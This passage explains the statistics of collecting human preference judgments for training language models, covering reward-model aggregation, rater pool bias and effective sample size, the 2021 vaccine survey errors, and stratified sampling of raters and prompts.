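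The answer with the higher win rate can have the lower average score. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers, and the other 10% find it offensive.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Score of the first answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of the second answer | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
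| Chance of choosing the second answer | 62% | under 0.01% | 56% |

A reward model trained on pooled judgments puts the second answer ahead by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Ranking by average score puts it behind by 0.6, because group B dislikes it much more strongly than group A prefers it.

Whether the reward model has made a mistake depends on the developer's aim. 56% is correct as an estimate of the preference share. Ranking by average score requires the strong assumption that scores from different people are comparable. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a large score difference means only that someone chooses consistently. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply each rater's score differences by a number for reliability. It's hard to tell from choices alone whether a rater is careful or has strong feelings.

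Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's scores because a person's choices determine their scores only up to an added constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those arbitrary constants, and equal weights are the natural choice. They also accept that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that in some cases people may not have stable scores.

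The Borda count depends on which other answers are in the dataset, which is a drawback even for a developer who doesn't care about strength of preference. Suppose one group scores two answers 6 and 1, and an equally large group scores them 3 and 9. The second answer is slightly ahead on both average score and win rate. If the developer adds a third answer that both groups score at 2, the first answer's Borda count rises to 0.62 and the second's is 0.55, so the order reverses even though neither group has changed its opinion of the first two answers. Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using scores they estimated from the responses of different political groups. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and change the top option for 136.

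### What anonymous judgments can't reveal

A developer who wants to rank answers by average score can't learn the ranking from pooled judgments alone. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any case with at least two answers and two types of people, each with their own scores. They assume that the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with the difference in scores, as it does under Bradley-Terry. Each judgment comes from a random person, and the dataset doesn't record who made it or which other judgments the same person made. Under these conditions, no method can beat guessing by a fixed margin for every possible set of scores, however many judgments it uses, as long as that number is finite and depends only on the margin and the average scores.

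One of their proofs replaces any group of people with a population in which 99.9% are indifferent between all answers and the other 0.1% have the original preferences, a thousand times as strong. The average scores stay the same, but every preference share is within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Raising the indifferent share further, and strengthening the remaining preferences to match, makes the data practically indistinguishable from coin flips, whatever the correct ranking is.

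Even a very large sample may not solve the problem for a single population, because two populations with opposite rankings can produce exactly the same data. In the population above, where 10% find the second answer offensive, that answer wins 56.02% of judgments and its average lead is −0.6. In another population, everyone mildly favors the second answer and chooses it 56.02% of the time, so its average lead is +0.24. Every possible set of anonymous judgments on this pair is as likely in one population as in the other, so any method will rank the answers wrongly in one as often as it ranks them correctly in the other.

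Statisticians call this a failure of identification. The estimate converges on 56.02% as judgments accumulate, but that number is compatible with both rankings, so even polling everyone on Earth once would not help the developer determine which ranking is right.

Knowing which judgments came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. Suppose each rater judges the pair twice, and the two choices are independent given the rater's preference. In the mildly favorable population, 31.4% of people choose the second answer both times. In the divided population, 34.9% do, because group A chooses more consistently than the overall rate suggests. With about 1,400 raters, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real raters may remember their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

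Shirali and colleagues use linked judgments in a similar way to estimate how much people's leads vary, then adjust DPO approximately for that variation. For an exact method, they assume that someone from every type judges every pair, and train only on the pairs where all types agree. This works because the odds of everyone choosing the first answer rather than everyone choosing the second are the product of each type's odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the types' leads, which gives the average.

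The exact method is wasteful because it discards the judgments on which types disagree. If three types are each evenly divided on a pair, they all agree only a quarter of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind must discard those judgments to converge on the right answer.

Shirali and colleagues tested the idea by relabeling Anthropic's public preference data with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on labels from random, unidentified types agreed with the average score on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. Anonymous labels therefore did fairly well in this simulation, even though no method can guarantee success with them. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging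 the scores. This uses all the judgments, including those where types disagree, but the developer has to know each rater's type.

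## Why pool bias does not shrink with more judgments

The error formulas above apply when a developer draws raters at random from the target population. Developers usually hire whoever is available through a vendor or a website. If those raters' preferences differ from the population's, collecting more judgments from them gives a more precise estimate of the raters' preferences but does not reduce that difference.

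### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. As a developer adds raters and judgments, the estimated preference share converges on the average among the people who can enter the pool.
2. The pool contains groups of people in different proportions from the target population.
3. Those groups differ in how often they choose the first answer of the pair.

It follows that the estimate converges on the wrong share, unless differences between several groups happen to cancel out. With two groups, A and B, the remaining error is the product of two gaps:

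bias = composition gap × preference gap

The composition gap is group A's share of the pool minus its share of the population. The preference gap is the percentage of group A that chooses the first answer minus the percentage of group B that does. Neither gap depends on the number of judgments. Unlike the chance imbalance in a small random pool, pool bias also shifts the result in the same direction every time the developer recruits.

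Suppose the population is half group A and half group B. On one pair, 70% of group A and 20% of group B choose the first answer, so the true share preferring it is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, and most people prefer the second answer. If group A makes up 80% of the pool, the estimate converges on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The bias is the 30-point composition gap multiplied by the 50-point preference gap, or 0.3 × 50 = 15 points.

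The table compares this skewed pool with a random sample of the population. Each judgment comes from a different person.

| Judgments | Random sample: wrong majority | Random sample: total error (points) | Skewed pool: wrong majority | Skewed pool: total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49.7 | 60% | 51.2 |
| 5 | 41% | 22.2 | 68% | 26.6 |
| 25 | 31% | 9.9 | 85% | 17.9 |
| 101 | 16% | 5.0 | 98% | 15.8 |
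| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 1.6 | over 99.9% | 15.1 |

With one judgment, the two designs are almost equally bad. As judgments are added, the random sample becomes more likely to show the right majority and the skewed pool more likely to show the wrong one. After 10,000 judgments from the skewed pool, the developer would report that 60% prefer the first answer, give or take 1 point. A reward model that matched these judgments would score the first answer 0.41 higher, while the population's split corresponds to a score 0.20 higher for the second. The developer would then tune the language model towards the answer that most people like less.

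### A ceiling on effective sample size

A random sample of n people has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. A pool with bias b has a mean squared error of at least b², however large it is. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the largest effective sample size the pool can reach:

ceiling = p(1 − p) / b²

In the two-group example, this is 0.2475/0.0225 = 11. No number of judgments from the skewed pool can estimate the share more accurately than 11 randomly drawn people would. The first 100 judgments already have an effective sample size of 9.9, so the next million increase it by only about one.

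Near an even split, a rater pool with a bias of 1 percentage point can give an estimate no more accurate than one from 2,500 random people with one judgment each. That ceiling falls to 100 people for a bias of 5 points and 25 people for 10 points. A dataset as large as Anthropic's, with 169,352 judgments, would therefore estimate an average over prompts no better than 100 such people if its bias in that average were 5 points.

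The ceiling from pool bias doesn't rise when the developer hires more people of the same kind, unlike the ceiling from reusing raters, which was 800 in the illustration with 40 raters. If a dataset has both problems, the errors add. With ceilings of 800 and 100, the combined ceiling is 1/(1/800 + 1/100), or about 89.

The ceiling is also roughly the sample size at which the bias equals the standard error. Below it, a developer gains more from adding people than from finding better ones. If the bias is 5 points and 40 people each judge an evenly split pair, the standard error is 7.9 points, which is larger than the bias. At 100 people the two are equal, and adding any number of people beyond that can reduce the total error by at most 29%.

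### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of any sample average as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a preference share p. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person. It is positive if people who would choose the first answer are more likely than others to be in the dataset.

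Let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and let f = n/N be the average of R. The dataset's average answer minus the population's average answer equals the covariance of R with the answers, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between R and the answers and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The difference is therefore ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. This formula is exact for every dataset, random or not, as long as people report their answers truthfully.

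With random sampling, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which cancels the N in the second factor, so population size drops out of the calculation. If people's answers are systematically related to their probability of being included, ρ stays roughly constant as the population grows, and N matters again. A dataset's error is √(N − 1) × ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

Matching the squared error to that of a random sample gives

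effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Even with a correlation of 0.05, a dataset covering half of all eligible voters in the United States, about 115 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the polls together had collected answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, he compared a large online survey with the official results in each state. The correlation was centered near zero for Hillary Clinton's voters and near −0.005 for Donald Trump's, which means Trump's voters were slightly less likely to be in the data. With ρ = −0.005 and f = 0.01, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 400.

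The bias formula gives the same answer. With an evenly split electorate, this correlation means about 0.95% of Trump's voters and 1.05% of the others responded. Trump's share of the responses is then 47.5%, the bias is 2.5 points, and the ceiling is 0.25/0.025² = 400. A 95% margin of error based on 2.3 million responses would be about 0.06 points. These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure the actual polls' quality, because the 2.3 million is a guess and the correlation comes from one survey before weighting.

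Meng sums up the danger as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Smaller samples are less misleading because their margins of error are wider. In the two-group example, a 95% confidence interval would include the true share about half the time with 40 people from the skewed pool, but almost never with 400.

The election's correlation doesn't carry over to rater pools, which are tiny by comparison. Suppose 1,000 raters represent a billion users, or one rater per million users. With ρ = 0.005 and an even split, the error would be 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 2.5, or 250 percentage points, but the largest possible error is 50. The correlation can't be that high in such a small pool. Meng gives the limit for an even split as √(f/(1 − f)), which is 0.001 here, and a pool reaches it only if all 1,000 raters choose the same answer.

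If Trump's voters are always about 10% less likely than others to respond, the bias is 2.5 points whether the polls reach one voter in a hundred or one in a million, but the correlation between responding and voting for Trump falls from 0.005 to 0.00005. For rater pools, it is therefore safer to estimate the bias, b, in percentage points and calculate the effective sample size as p(1 − p)/b².

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

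Meng's correlation depends on the answers of people outside the dataset, so researchers can rarely measure it. They could during the 2021 US vaccination campaign because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

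| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Error in mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | Households with a phone number or email address on file | 14 |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by mail | 4.2 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys almost never did. In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The ceiling formula gives a similar figure for May, when the error was 17 points: at most 0.25/0.17², or about 9.

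All three surveys had already weighted their responses to correct for some differences from the population. The official count was imperfect, but even a 5% error in it would leave the two large surveys at least 14 and 11 points too high. Reinhart and Tibshirani, designers of the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it overestimated vaccination. They point out that people can also misreport their own behavior, so who responded may not explain the whole error.

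Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) reports a median error of 39 points for Facebook's survey in India, which had about 25,000 responses a week. A telephone survey there with about 2,700 responses was off by 16 points.

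### Coverage, selection and non-response

A pool can fail to represent the population in several ways, which require different remedies. *Coverage* bias arises when the recruiters' list leaves out people whose preferences differ from those of the people on it. *Selection* bias arises from how recruiters choose people from the list. *Non-response* bias arises when the people who accept the invitation differ from those who ignore it.

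The Facebook survey invited a random sample of active users, so its most likely problems were coverage and non-response. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for about 81% of the households on its list, and it needed roughly a million invitations to get 75,000 responses. Ipsos got responses from about half of the panel members it invited. It also gave tablets and internet access to panel members without internet at home. In one wave, only 21 respondents, 1% of the sample, were in this "offline" group, but leaving them out would have raised the error by half a percentage point.

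Rater pools have the same stages. A crowdsourcing website covers only people who have heard of it, can read its language and live where it operates. Selection includes qualification tests and a vendor's choice of whom to hire. When OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its researchers, it selected people by their opinions, which can affect a preference dataset more directly than selecting them by age or country. Non-response occurs when people see a task and skip it, or quit because the material upsets them.

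Modest differences at each stage are enough to turn the evenly split population of the two-group example into the 80/20 pool.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group A's share | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 45% |
| Have an account on the website | 300 | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| Pass the screening test | 150 | 60 | 71% | 56% |
| Accept the task | 60 | 15 | 80% | 60% |

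Each stage adds 4 to 6 points of bias. Better pay might persuade more people to accept the task, but it wouldn't bring in those who failed the test or don't have an account. Even if the developer dropped the test and every account holder took part, the bias would still be 5 points.

The table's figures hold only if the raters in the pool are typical of their groups, and they may not be. Suppose members of group B who join the website think more like group A, and 40% of them choose the first answer instead of 20%. The pool then converges on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, so the bias grows from 15 to 19 points. Counting how many raters belong to each group wouldn't reveal that the group B raters are atypical.

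### When the bias is small

The two-group example uses large gaps to make the effect visible. On many pairs, the groups will mostly agree, especially when one answer is plainly wrong or badly written. If the composition gap stays at 30 points, the bias is proportional to the preference gap, and the ceiling is inversely proportional to the square of the preference gap.

| Preference gap (points) | Bias (points) | Ceiling near an even split |
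|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 6 | 69 |
| 10 | 3 | 278 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1,111 |

If groups differ by only 5 points, an 80/20 pool is good enough for most purposes. But reporting how much of the variation people's traits explain can make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. In PluriHarms, traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings. If two equally large groups chose the first of two answers 57.5% and 42.5% of the time, group membership would also explain 2.3% of the variation. That 15-point gap would give the 80/20 pool a bias of 4.5 points and a ceiling of about 120 people.

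Biases can also cancel across prompts. In the earlier illustration with three prompts, group A makes up 70% of the population. If group A made up 90% of the pool, the estimated share for the reply to the grieving friend would be 10 points too low, while the estimates for the recipe and the job application would each be 2 points too high. Weighted by traffic, the average would be only 0.4 points too low. This pool would be accurate enough for estimating the average, but not for estimating the share for the reply to the grieving friend. If one group prefers short answers on every topic, the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel.

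Comparing two measurements from the same pool removes some bias too. Suppose a new version of the model raises by 10 points the share who like its answer in both groups. The skewed pool's estimate rises from 60% to 70% and the true share from 45% to 55%, so the pool measures the improvement correctly. But if only group A's share rises by 10 points, the pool's estimate rises by 8 points and the true share by 5.

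Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey on similar grounds. They designed it to detect changes and compare places, and they argue that Meng's measure applies only to estimates of a population average. They estimate that a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. Yang and colleagues found that the US survey had a median effective sample size of about 10,000 for the weekly change in the vaccination rate, compared with 15 for the rate itself.

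Bradley and colleagues object that the two large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. This is compatible with a median error of only 0.7 points in the weekly change, because errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied. Similarly, when a developer compares each new model with the last one, each comparison might be nearly right while the models drift steadily towards the pool's tastes.

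A larger pool can be more varied, but only if the developer recruits in new places. In a pool of 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, adding 1,000 people from the same source would leave the bias at 15 points. Recruiting 600 people from group B alone would remove it, provided they were typical of their group. The PRISM researchers found that workers on Prolific outside the United States and Britain were concentrated in Europe and North America. They got a wider spread by setting up 33 country-specific studies with quotas, but their 1,500 raters were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

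Instructions can shrink the preference gap. Suppose a guideline favors the first answer, and raters follow it in 60% of their judgments and their own taste in the rest. Group A then chooses the first answer 88% of the time and group B 68%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 20 and the composition bias from 15 points to 6. This is an improvement if the developer wants raters to apply its standard. But the judgments no longer measure only the raters' own preferences, and the pool now chooses the first answer 84% of the time, although only 45% of the population prefers it.

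### Evidence from preference data

Nobody has an official count of what people prefer, so studies of preference data compare groups of raters with one another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tests how the choice of raters affects the people who live with the result. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, without guidelines on what makes a good answer.

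In the experiment, a small group of participants selected the model with the highest average rating, and the researchers then calculated how well that model suited other people. They measured this by the model's average rating and by how often people rated its answer to their opening prompt highest. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the US census. The others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated the draws many times and did the same for Britain.

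Smaller random groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well, as the variance formulas predict. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole US sample than random groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people appeared to choose better than random groups for the sample as a whole, but they made worse choices for people who weren't white. A biased pool can choose better than an unbiased one of the same size if its choices vary less from draw to draw and its favorite is close to the majority's. This may explain the result, but Kirk and colleagues don't test it.

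Kirk and colleagues mostly present these results as distributions, so it is hard to tell how large the losses were. The experiment also can't measure all of the pool bias, because even the census-matched participants came from Prolific. Better sampling has limits too, because people in the US sample chose the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, so any single model would disappoint many of them.

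The rankings of the 21 models also changed with the raters' location. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States. Some of this could be chance, since the rankings of the top ten models also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people.

Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, which makes groups harder to compare. Ali, Zhao and colleagues avoided this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) by drawing every rater's items from one common set. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person used five-point scales to rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

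All the raters had read definitions of the five qualities, but people who rated the same answer still disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds. In that case, if half of women's ratings reached a certain level of toxicity, about 45% of men's would. If half of white participants' ratings reached a certain level of emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants' would.

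Gaps of 5 and 9 points are much smaller than the 50-point gap in the two-group example. With a composition gap of 30 points, they would produce biases of about 1.5 and 2.7 points, and ceilings of roughly 1,100 and 340 people. Choices between two answers could show smaller gaps, because differences in strictness would largely cancel out.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They repeated each comparison on seven models and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the results.

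| Raters compared | Quality | Difference in the trained models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the last of these differences. The effects also didn't spread from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

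GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness, and its judgments matched human experts' 85% of the time but may not match each group's. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This may be because stricter raters give the model more to correct. The experiment shows that the composition of the pool changes a model's behavior, but not which model each group would prefer.

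Each comparison replaced one group entirely with another. If the effect is proportional to the difference in composition, moving from an evenly split pool to an 80/20 one would change the scores by only 0.010 to 0.015. These are averages over many prompts, so the change on a particular prompt could be much larger.

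## Stratifying raters and prompts before sampling

A rater pool can contain the wrong mix of groups because some people are less able or willing to join or, in a small random sample, by chance. A developer who knows each group's share of the target population can set the mix in advance through *stratified sampling*. The developer divides the population into groups called *strata*, decides how many people to draw from each, and selects them at random within each stratum. In the earlier example, where group B is 30% of the population, about one in nine random pools of 40 contained eight or fewer members of group B, while a stratified pool of 40 always contains 12.

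### Quotas leave open who volunteers

Stratified sampling requires a list of the people in each stratum. Developers who recruit through a website or a vendor rarely have one, so they set *quotas* instead. They might accept volunteers until the pool has 500 men and 500 women. Quotas fix the size of each group, but the volunteers may not be typical of it.

In the evenly split population from the pool bias example, 45% of people preferred the first answer, but the skewed pool converged on 64% when its group B members were unusually similar to group A. A quota of half from each group would lower this to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. The bias falls from 19 points to 10, but the pool still favors the wrong answer. A stratified sample, drawn at random from each group, would remove the remaining bias if everyone drawn took part. If many refuse, it has the same problem as a quota.

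Quotas also tend to cover one trait at a time. A pool that is half women and half under 35 could consist entirely of young women and older men.

### The variance of a stratified sample

Let W_h be the share of the population in stratum h, p_h the preference share in that stratum, and n_h the number of raters drawn from it. The developer multiplies each stratum's observed share by W_h and adds up the results. The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up too:

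variance = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

The symbol Σ means a sum over all strata. Under *proportional allocation*, a stratum with 30% of the population gets 30% of the n raters. Substituting n_h = W_h × n gives

variance = Σ W_h × p_h(1 − p_h)/n

To compare this with the p(1 − p)/n of a simple random sample, we can split p(1 − p) into disagreement within the strata and differences between them:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h × p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h × (p_h − p)²

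Proportional allocation removes the second part, because the number of raters from each group no longer varies by chance. The table shows the effect for two groups of equal size.

| Shares in the two groups | Variance × n, simple random sample | Variance × n, stratified sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 65% and 55% | 0.24 | 0.2375 | 1% |

One hundred stratified raters are as good as 120 random ones in the first case and 101 in the second. Stratifying reduces the number of raters needed by the share of the variance that group membership explains, which is very small when the groups differ by only 10 points.

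Getting the mix right matters more when the pool would otherwise be skewed. If two groups' preference rates differ by 10 points and one group's share of the pool is off by 30 points, the estimate is biased by 3 points. Correct proportions remove that bias if the raters are typical of their groups, though they barely affect the variance.

### How many raters to draw from each group

Proportional allocation isn't always the most precise design. Adding one rater to stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer should move raters there until the reductions are equal. This happens when

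n_h is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

This rule, called *Neyman allocation* after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. With shares of 80% and 40% in two equal groups, the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.49, so 45 of 100 raters should come from the first group and 55 from the second. This lowers the variance by only another 1%, because the standard deviation stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any share from 20% to 80%.

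Cost can matter more. If raters in one group cost four times as much, that group should, by the same reasoning, get half as many raters as it otherwise would. Zhang and colleagues report that the vendor that recruited raters for Community Alignment paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

A developer who wants a separate estimate for each group should usually draw equal numbers from each group, because the precision of a group's estimate depends on how many of its members are sampled, not on its share of the population. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, opinion within each group is evenly divided, and the developer can afford 1,000 raters.

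| Allocation | Raters from A | Raters from B | Margin for A (points) | Margin for B (points) | Margin for everyone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

Equal allocation more than halves the margin of error for group B, but the 1,000 raters then give a population estimate only as precise as one from about 610 randomly sampled raters. To get that estimate, the developer also has to weight group A's result nine times as heavily as group B's. If the developer trained a reward model on the unweighted judgments, group B would count as half of the population.

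Measuring the gap between two groups takes more people than measuring either group, because both estimates contribute error. For a margin of 5 points on the gap, the developer needs 769 people from each group, compared with 385 for the same margin on one group alone.

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people using equal allocation. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, although India has more than 20 times as many people as Italy. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, so about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt. If we treat them as a random sample, the margin of error for any answer's share in one country is at most about 3 percentage points.

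### The cost of small groups

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the preference share on one pair within a group that is 2% of the population. A random sample needs 385/0.02 = 19,250 people to include 385 members of the group on average. If the developer has a list of the group's members, it can sample 385 people from the list instead. Without a list, it can ask 19,250 people one screening question and give the pair only to the 385 or so who qualify, which is much cheaper than paying everyone to judge it.

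Combining traits multiplies the number of groups. Five countries, two genders, four age bands and three education levels make 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 120 cells. At 385 people per cell, the developer needs 46,200 people, even if it can recruit directly into every cell. Adding three categories of political views would raise this to 138,600.

The developer needs a sample that large only to get an estimate for every combination of traits. If the developer wants estimates only for each country, gender, age band and education level separately, 1,925 people spread evenly over the cells are enough. That gives 385 people per country and more for every category of the other traits. But each cell then has only about 16 people, so an estimate for a group such as Italian women over 55 with a university degree would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

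### How much demographics explain

Group differences in real ratings can be statistically clear and still explain little of the variation. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analyzed the D3CODE dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions rated how offensive social media comments were on a five-point scale. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. But individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

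If each person rated one comment, stratifying by country would reduce the variance by at most about 3.6%. The reduction is larger when raters make many judgments, because more of the error then comes from lasting differences between raters. Individuals, countries and regions together account for 43.1% of the variance, and the 3.6 points that stratifying could remove are about 8% of that. The other 92% comes from differences between people in the same country, which only more raters can reduce.

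These were ratings of single comments. A rater's strictness affects such ratings more than it affects choices between two answers, so the shares for preference data could be quite different.

A developer could stratify raters by values instead of nationality, but would have to survey people's values before choosing raters. The D3CODE raters filled in a questionnaire on moral concerns, such as the importance of avoiding harm to others. Within a country, people who scored one point higher on this concern, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on average. The standard deviation of ratings within a region was at least 1.19 in the four regions for which Davani and colleagues report it in the text, so concern about harm would also explain little of the variation in ratings.

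Averages can hide groups that react differently to particular texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyzed datasets of harmful language with a model that gives each rater an individual adjustment. In the two datasets analyzed in full, no rater characteristic kept a clear effect of its own, but some mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset of Reddit comments, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the characteristics may still have had effects of their own.

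Stratifying raters by age could therefore help on a particular pair even if it does almost nothing for the average. On the grieving friend pair, for example, where groups A and B differ by 50 points, stratifying by group would reduce the variance by 21%.

### Stratifying prompts

The same formulas apply to prompts. A developer can sort a log of prompts by topic, draw a fixed number from each topic, and weight each topic's results by its share of traffic. This guarantees that rare topics appear in the sample.

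Stratifying prompts by topic adds more precision when more of the error comes from the choice of prompts. In the earlier crossed design, 100 raters judged the same 100 prompts, and the standard error was 2.5 points. If differences between topics account for 40% of the variance across prompts, stratifying by topic lowers the standard error to 2.1 points, as using many more prompts would. If the 100 raters instead cover 10,000 prompts with one judgment each, the choice of prompts contributes so little error that stratifying reduces the variance by only about 1%.

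Developers can also stratify by how much disagreement they expect. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 98% of people will choose the shorter answer on half of all prompts, and that people will be evenly split on the other half. If each judgment comes from a different person on a different prompt, proportional allocation reduces the variance by 30% compared with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation puts only 22% of the judgments on the prompts where people agree and reduces the variance by 47%. Neyman allocation is much more useful here than in the example with shares of 80% and 40%, because the strata differ much more in spread.

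Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated a similar design on 1.7 million comments from news sites. They wanted to estimate how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed, which was 4.1% of those it let through. They divided the comments into strata using a language model's toxicity scores. The spread within a stratum isn't known in advance, so they labeled a small pilot sample from each one to approximate Neyman allocation. Compared with simple random sampling, the best designs cut the number of labels needed by up to half, while the worst did no better. Mistakes by the language model made the design less efficient but didn't bias the estimate, because the labels still came from people. Most strata needed few labels because toxic comments were rare, so a developer would save fewer labels if most of its prompts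 divide people.

When an AI judge has already judged every pair and people check a sample, a different basis for strata makes sense. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) studies this for essays that a language model has scored. The estimate is the model's average score plus a correction based on its errors in the sample that people scored. The paper shows that strata help most when the model's average error differs between them, whether or not the scores do. If an AI judge overestimates the popularity of short answers by 10 points on recipes and underestimates it by 10 points on condolences, the developer should stratify by those topics. With equal traffic and roughly even splits, this would remove about 4% of the variance from the human sample.

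Oversampling contested prompts changes what the raw average describes. Half of D3CODE's 4,554 comments came from a random sample weighted toward comments on which earlier raters had disagreed, 40% mentioned social groups, and 10% contained moral language. The share of these comments that people find offensive therefore doesn't estimate the share on social media as a whole. Zhang and colleagues similarly chose the types of prompts for Community Alignment's shared set partly because preferences on them had varied most in their survey. They also told the language model that wrote these prompts to avoid subjects such as politics and physical health, though raters could raise them in their own prompts.

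### Community Alignment

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to match quotas through a commercial vendor. They gave the vendor target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Where data existed, the targets were based on people who use generative AI rather than all adults.

The vendor could usually invite people who matched the targets, but the people who did the work were a different mix. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that they needed help by video call. All raters needed some English to read the instructions, which may have excluded less educated people outside the United States. But even among US raters, only 8% had no education beyond secondary school.

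Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave to recruit more people from the missing groups, then selected a subset in each country that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. The table shows the full pool and the subset. The margins assume random sampling, an even split and one judgment per person. The numbers of older raters come from the published percentages.

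| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Margin for the subset (points) | Aged 55+, all raters | Aged 55+, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 3.5 | 50 | 46 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 4.1 | 55 | 46 |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 5.2 | 82 | 63 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 5.8 | 47 | 47 |
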